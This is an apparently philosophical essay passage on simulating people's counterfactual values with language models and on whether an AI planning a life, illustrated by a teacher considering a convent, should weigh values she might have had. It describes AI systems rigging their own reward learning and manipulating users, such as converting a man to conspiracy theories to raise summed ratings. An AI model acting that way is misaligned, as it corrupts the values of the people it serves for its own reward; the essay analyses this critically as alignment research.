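A further study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, suggests that models make only limited use of whose life a story describes. The study simulated 100 people from a long-running British panel and measured the gap between the simulated and real distributions of answers. For one model the gap was 7.15 with a fixed profile, 5.29 when the model could look up relevant events from the person's life, and 5.57 with random events. Random events thus produced about 85 per cent of the improvement that relevant events did, and the percentage was almost the same for two other models. A method that also trained a small add-on to the model for each person reduced the gap to 3.45, so individual histories may help more when a model is trained on them.

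The same researchers found that models with only a fixed profile make people from the same social group too alike and different groups too distinct. In the worked example, such a model would overstate the variance of .25 between countries and understate the variance of .30 within each country.

Simulated people also react too uniformly to events. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 invented characters through 11 life events, such as divorce and unemployment, and measured their personalities before and after. The changes were usually smaller than in real people, and the variation between characters was three to four times too small. If the same were true of values, a spread of .55 would come out between .14 and .18, and the nurse's values would look far less contingent than they are.

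Imagining a different life for the same person is harder still, because changing one detail of a description can lead a model to assume that other details have changed too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the price of a product and found that the model also changed its assumptions about competitors' prices and what the customer had paid last time. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives the example of a model that chooses a different colour of phone case for a simulated user when the user's attitude to risk changes. Similarly, if a researcher replaces Oslo with Manila in the nurse's life story, the model will probably describe a typical woman from Manila, with different ancestors and therefore different genes, which gives an average over people who lived that life rather than V(g, h) for the nurse.

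Gui and Toubia found that simulations improved when they told the model about the experiment, including which detail they were varying. A researcher could likewise tell a model that the nurse had an identical twin who grew up in Manila, and ask for that twin's answers. But the model has learned from very few real cases of this kind. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes even simulating how people change over time as an unsolved problem.

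Separated twins would provide a direct test. Researchers could give a model the first twin's answers and life story, plus the second twin's life story with any answers or opinions removed, and ask it to predict the second twin's answers. With the numbers in the worked example, the first twin's score alone would account for .4² = .16 of the variation in the second twin's. Perfect knowledge of V(g, h) would account for .70, because the other .30 is measurement error. If a model did no better than .16, the life stories would have added nothing useful to its predictions. None of the simulations described here has been tested this way.

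## Whether an AI should act on the values a person might have had

Teresa, a 27-year-old teacher, is a devout Catholic who still lives in the town where she grew up. She asks an AI to help her plan the rest of her life and mentions that she is thinking of entering a convent. If the family studies apply to her, she is Catholic mainly because her parents were, although her genes probably contribute a good deal to how devout she is. Raised by other parents, she might have been just as serious about another religion, or had no religion at all.

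The AI could do four things with this knowledge. It could ignore it and serve the values she has. It could average over the values she might have had. It could act only where most of her possible selves would agree. Or it could serve the values she has, but treat the range of values she might have had as a reason to be wary of steps she can't undo.

These policies can lead to very different advice. Suppose 40 of every 100 possible Teresas are devout Catholics, the other 60 have no religion, and they rate six plans from 0 to 10 as follows (all numbers are invented).

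| Plan | Devout Teresas (40) | Secular Teresas (60) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the convent for life | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Try convent life for a year | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Pursue a career and go to church occasionally | 4 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Pursue a career and give up religion | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Get help only with savings and health | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Get no help | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Under the first policy, the AI helps Teresa enter the convent for life. The second policy, averaging, favours a career with occasional churchgoing, which neither group would choose and which Teresa rates below getting no help. The result of the third policy depends on what counts as "most". If a bare majority is enough, the 60 outvote her and the AI steers her towards a life without religion, which she rates at 0. If nine in ten have to prefer a plan to no help, the AI can help only with her savings and health. The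 fourth policy favours the trial year, which she likes almost as much as entering for life.

### Should her other selves have a vote?

The argument for considering the values Teresa might have had starts with the fact that she didn't choose her parents. After a different childhood, the same AI would have worked just as hard to keep her out of the convent. An AI can also make this accident of upbringing matter more than it otherwise would. A friend from her parish might lend her a book, but an AI that picks her reading, her friends and her children's school could ensure that she never meets a serious objection to her faith.

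Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this kind of entrenchment lock-in. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man named Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. Updating it with his latest wishes may not help, because by then he may ask for the same encouragement.

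The other Teresas aren't asking for anything, and none of them will have to get up before dawn to pray or live without a salary. A defender of averaging could answer that a good planner also considers Teresa at fifty, who isn't asking for anything yet either and may have different values. But Teresa at fifty will have to live with the plan, unlike a Teresa raised by atheists, who will never exist. This seems to me a decisive objection to giving the other versions a vote.

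If 60 per cent of the people Teresa might have become would reject the convent, that might still be evidence that she is wrong about what is good for her. This is the argument from upbringing again, and it applies more to her belief that God is calling her than to her love of her parish. But upbringing explains the secular versions' unbelief as much as it explains her faith. The percentage mostly reflects how many homes of each kind there are. A century earlier, when nearly every home in her town might have been Catholic, the same method would have supported the convent.

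Some of the values Teresa might have had are also unreliable guides, because she would have learned them in a sect that forbids outside reading or a state that punishes belief. The AI could leave these out, but someone would have to decide which upbringings count as indoctrination. A bishop and a humanist would probably disagree about a school that teaches the catechism every morning, and about one that never mentions God.

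Defenders of the distribution can raise the same objection against serving a person's actual values. If Teresa's own parents cut her off from everyone outside the church, an AI that serves her actual values is serving the results of indoctrination. That is a good reason for the AI to ask her how she came by her faith and whether she has ever been free to question it, but it can do so without estimating what she would have believed in a hundred other homes.

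### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers already use hypothetical selves to explain what is good for a person. On an ideal advisor account, the best plan for Teresa is the one a fully informed, clear-thinking Teresa would want her actual self to follow. This advisor is an improved version of the actual Teresa, not a Teresa raised in another home. But if full information includes knowing what other lives are like, the advisor also needs to know what the secular lives she might have led are like.

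In the 1990s the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could know all of these lives from the inside. For a nun who has never doubted, the absence of doubt is part of what convent life is like. An adviser who remembers years as a contented atheist can't experience convent life that way. If she forgets those years, she can no longer compare the two lives.

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, objected that people's existing character shapes how they take in information. What an adviser feels when she imagines the silence of a chapel depends on her temperament and her past. Learning what every possible life is like would change the adviser so much that Teresa might have no reason to defer to the adviser's preferences.

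The order in which the adviser learns things may also matter. An adviser who reads Augustine before Bertrand Russell might reach a different view from one who reads Russell first, even though both end up with the same information. It is also unclear who should choose the procedure. Teresa might say that nobody thinks clearly about a vocation without praying, while a secular designer would leave prayer out. Letting an already improved Teresa decide is circular, because the procedure is what improves her. Her approval would also be weak evidence that the procedure is good, because people who have been successfully brainwashed approve of what was done to them.

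Imagined versions of a person can still be useful advisers if none of them makes the final decision. If every well-informed version of Teresa that the AI can plausibly imagine regrets joining this particular convent, she should probably hear why. But if she learns that one idealised version of her would leave the Church, she could reasonably conclude that something went wrong in the idealisation. Teresa herself, not another imagined version of her, still has to decide which ones to trust.

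### Extrapolated volition and spread

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In its simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

In harder cases, the AI needs a way to measure how far it can trust its extrapolation, and Yudkowsky suggests three quantities. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If Teresa would drop her plan on learning that the convent is about to close, all three are small and the AI can tell her about the closure. If she could just as easily become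 a contented nun as lose her faith, the spread is large.

Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. That unpredictability should also weaken a recommendation more than it weakens a warning. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have.

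This is close to the fourth policy, except that Yudkowsky's extrapolation starts from people as they are, so its spread covers the futures open to Teresa rather than the childhoods she might have had. The two spreads can differ greatly, because a faith that depends almost entirely on her parents may still be very likely to last.

The difference affects when she should wait. Say that a year's delay costs her 1 point if she keeps her faith, that permanent vows cost her 10 points if she later loses it, and that a year would be enough to reveal which will happen. If p is the chance that she will lose her faith, waiting is better when

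10p > 1 − p

or when p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. The 60 per cent of possible childhoods that would have made her secular is the wrong number to use for p. In the panel studies, adults' religious affiliation changed little, so p could be far lower.

The other childhoods Teresa could have had are somewhat relevant to p, because some views last only until something disturbs them, as the experiment in Mizoram suggests. If she has never had a close friend outside the Church, her faith is largely untested, and the AI has more reason to suggest waiting. If she has spent ten years among sceptics and still believes, the AI has less reason to suggest it, although the range of childhoods she could have had is the same.

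Catholic religious orders already require a novitiate and several years of temporary vows before permanent ones, so the warning would do Teresa little harm. Other decisions are harder to postpone. If an AI always advised a woman to keep her options open, and she put off choosing between a convent and a family until she was 45, she might no longer be able to have children.

Yudkowsky did not intend extrapolation to justify friends overruling each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. In the later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends the scheme only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target, and it was never meant for planning one believer's career.

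### Debunked values

An AI might also distrust a value because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that natural selection produced some of our moral values without regard to whether they are correct. Cohen raised much the same doubt about values that come from upbringing.

Teresa's faith came from her parents rather than from natural selection, but the AI faces much the same choice about how far to revise a value with a doubtful history. Dale and Saad think AI systems should err towards revising too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. Revising one value correctly could also lead an AI to revise another wrongly. They imagine an AI that correctly gives up a bias against other species because it comes from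 tribalism, then gives up the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Similarly, an AI that learned to discount Teresa's faith because of its origin might go on to discount her devotion to her mother.

Whether an AI should act on the values a person might have had depends partly on how much the AI can affect. Dale and Saad say there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. An AI that could shape humanity's whole future should not depend on one person's preferences. So the origin of Teresa's faith is a weak reason to second-guess her about the convent, but a stronger one if she wants help writing a country's school curriculum. She might also want the AI to consider such arguments, and then it would have to consider them to serve her actual values.

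For powerful systems, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which acts only when its members largely agree. A small test might use three copies of a language model, one playing a utilitarian, one a believer in moral duties and one a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If they could act only by consensus, one vote against would prevent the killing.

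This resembles the third policy, with a varied group of AIs in place of one person's possible selves. The advantage is that the AIs exist and can give reasons. But it works only if doing nothing for a while is safe. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't safe in combat or on a motorway, and it isn't always safe with a life plan either.

### What Teresa would value without the AI

A narrower counterfactual keeps Teresa's parents, church and childhood the same and removes only the AI's influence. Designers have a practical reason to consider it, because an AI that is rewarded for achieving someone's goals while learning what they are may benefit from changing those goals.

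*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 with that goal and 1 with medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and wants the most reward, it will ask the mother. It then appears to be learning its goal when it is really choosing it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

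If the parents are certain to agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks. The process is uninfluenceable because the answer reveals a fact that the child can't alter. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has a 50 per cent chance of each goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't push the result in a chosen direction and the process is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines its goal.

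An AI that plans Teresa's life could be in the child's position. If it gets credit for satisfying her goals, and a comfortable parish life is easier to arrange than a vocation, it gains by sending her to talk to a happily married friend rather than a nun. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy that makes any such learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the AI could aim at the goal its designers would have settled on if they had never switched it on. It would have no reason to try to change that goal, because nothing it does could affect it.

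Carroll and colleagues show how strong the incentive to influence people can be. In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will have a total of

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

after three rounds, and so it gains by converting him. They compare eight targets that an AI might pursue when a person's values can change, and find problems with all of them.

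An AI could aim to satisfy the person's initial values, which is the first policy applied over time. This can cause misery as well as lock-in. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became. If convent life would turn Teresa against religion, the first policy could make her miserable too.

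Another target uses the values the person would have had without the AI. If θ stands for a set of values and R_θ for how someone with those values would rate what happens at time t, the AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ at time t | no AI) × R_θ

This is also an average, but it starts from Teresa as she is now. Suppose that without the AI she would have a 90 per cent chance of staying devout and a 10 per cent chance of losing her faith. If we use the ratings from the first table and give a lapsed Teresa the same ratings as the secular ones, the convent scores .9 × 10 + .1 × 0 = 9.0, the trial year 8.2 and occasional churchgoing 4.4. In the average over childhoods, occasional churchgoing scored higher than both of the others.

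The narrower counterfactual avoids giving weight to people who will never exist, but it treats whatever would have happened anyway as the standard. Teresa's parents and priest would still influence her without the AI, and she may have turned to it because she wanted to hear from someone else. An AI that aims only for the values she would have reached without it gives up the chance to help her improve on them. It may also become harder to say what her life would be like without AI once her friends, school and parish all use it.

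Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious target of their own. The AI may act only if every set of values that the person could come to hold would rate the expected result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(no action), for every reachable θ

If Teresa could still become secular, the only plan in the table that passes is help with savings and health. This rule is the third policy with unanimity instead of a majority, and in several of their own examples it leaves the AI unable to do anything. Only "reachable" versions of Teresa have a veto, which includes one who might lose her faith next year but not one raised by atheists.

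### Which changes are legitimate?

We can't tell from the numbers alone that Bob's conversion is manipulation, although it looks like it. The same numbers could describe a girl who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, which most people would call education. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that the story behind a change can alter how we judge it even when the mathematics stays the same.

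Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish changes that come from learning or reasoning from what they call genuine value change. If Teresa gives up her plan because she finds out how the convent treats its novices, she is better informed, and an AI could reasonably aim at what she would want once she knew. If her faith slowly fades, or she decides to adopt a new way of life, her later values may be no better informed than her earlier ones. People's values can also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An AI therefore needs a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is no obvious way to do this.

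One possible test of an influence on someone's values is whether it could have instilled any other values just as easily. A technique that could as easily make a person a Catholic, a Marxist or a gambler gives them no reason to be any of these. But ordinary childhood fails this test. Children become attached to whatever parents and home town they have, and few people think all such attachments are illegitimate. The test works better for adults, who can compare what they hear with what they already believe. It also helps to ask whether the AI is open about what it is doing and whether the person could still change their mind afterwards. People who disagree about God could agree on the answers to those questions.

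Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the person wants and doesn't pretend to know the best option when two are hard to compare. It helps the person make an informed choice and lets their values change through exploration and reflection, but doesn't manipulate those values. Society has to work out what else the role requires. This leaves a lot undecided, because nobody has precisely distinguished manipulation from legitimate ways of changing someone's values. But teachers and counsellors also help people whose values are changing, and they usually do so acceptably without a theory of which changes are legitimate.

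A good assistant would help Teresa visit the convent, talk to nuns who stayed and women who left, and find out whether she could return to teaching. It would take her faith as the starting point and mention her upbringing only if she wanted to discuss it or had never had a chance to question it. It should treat unbelievers the same way. A man raised by atheists who plans to cut off his sister because she has become a nun might also have held different views if he had grown up in another home, and his decision may also be hard to undo. An AI that mentioned Teresa's upbringing but not his would be taking sides about religion.
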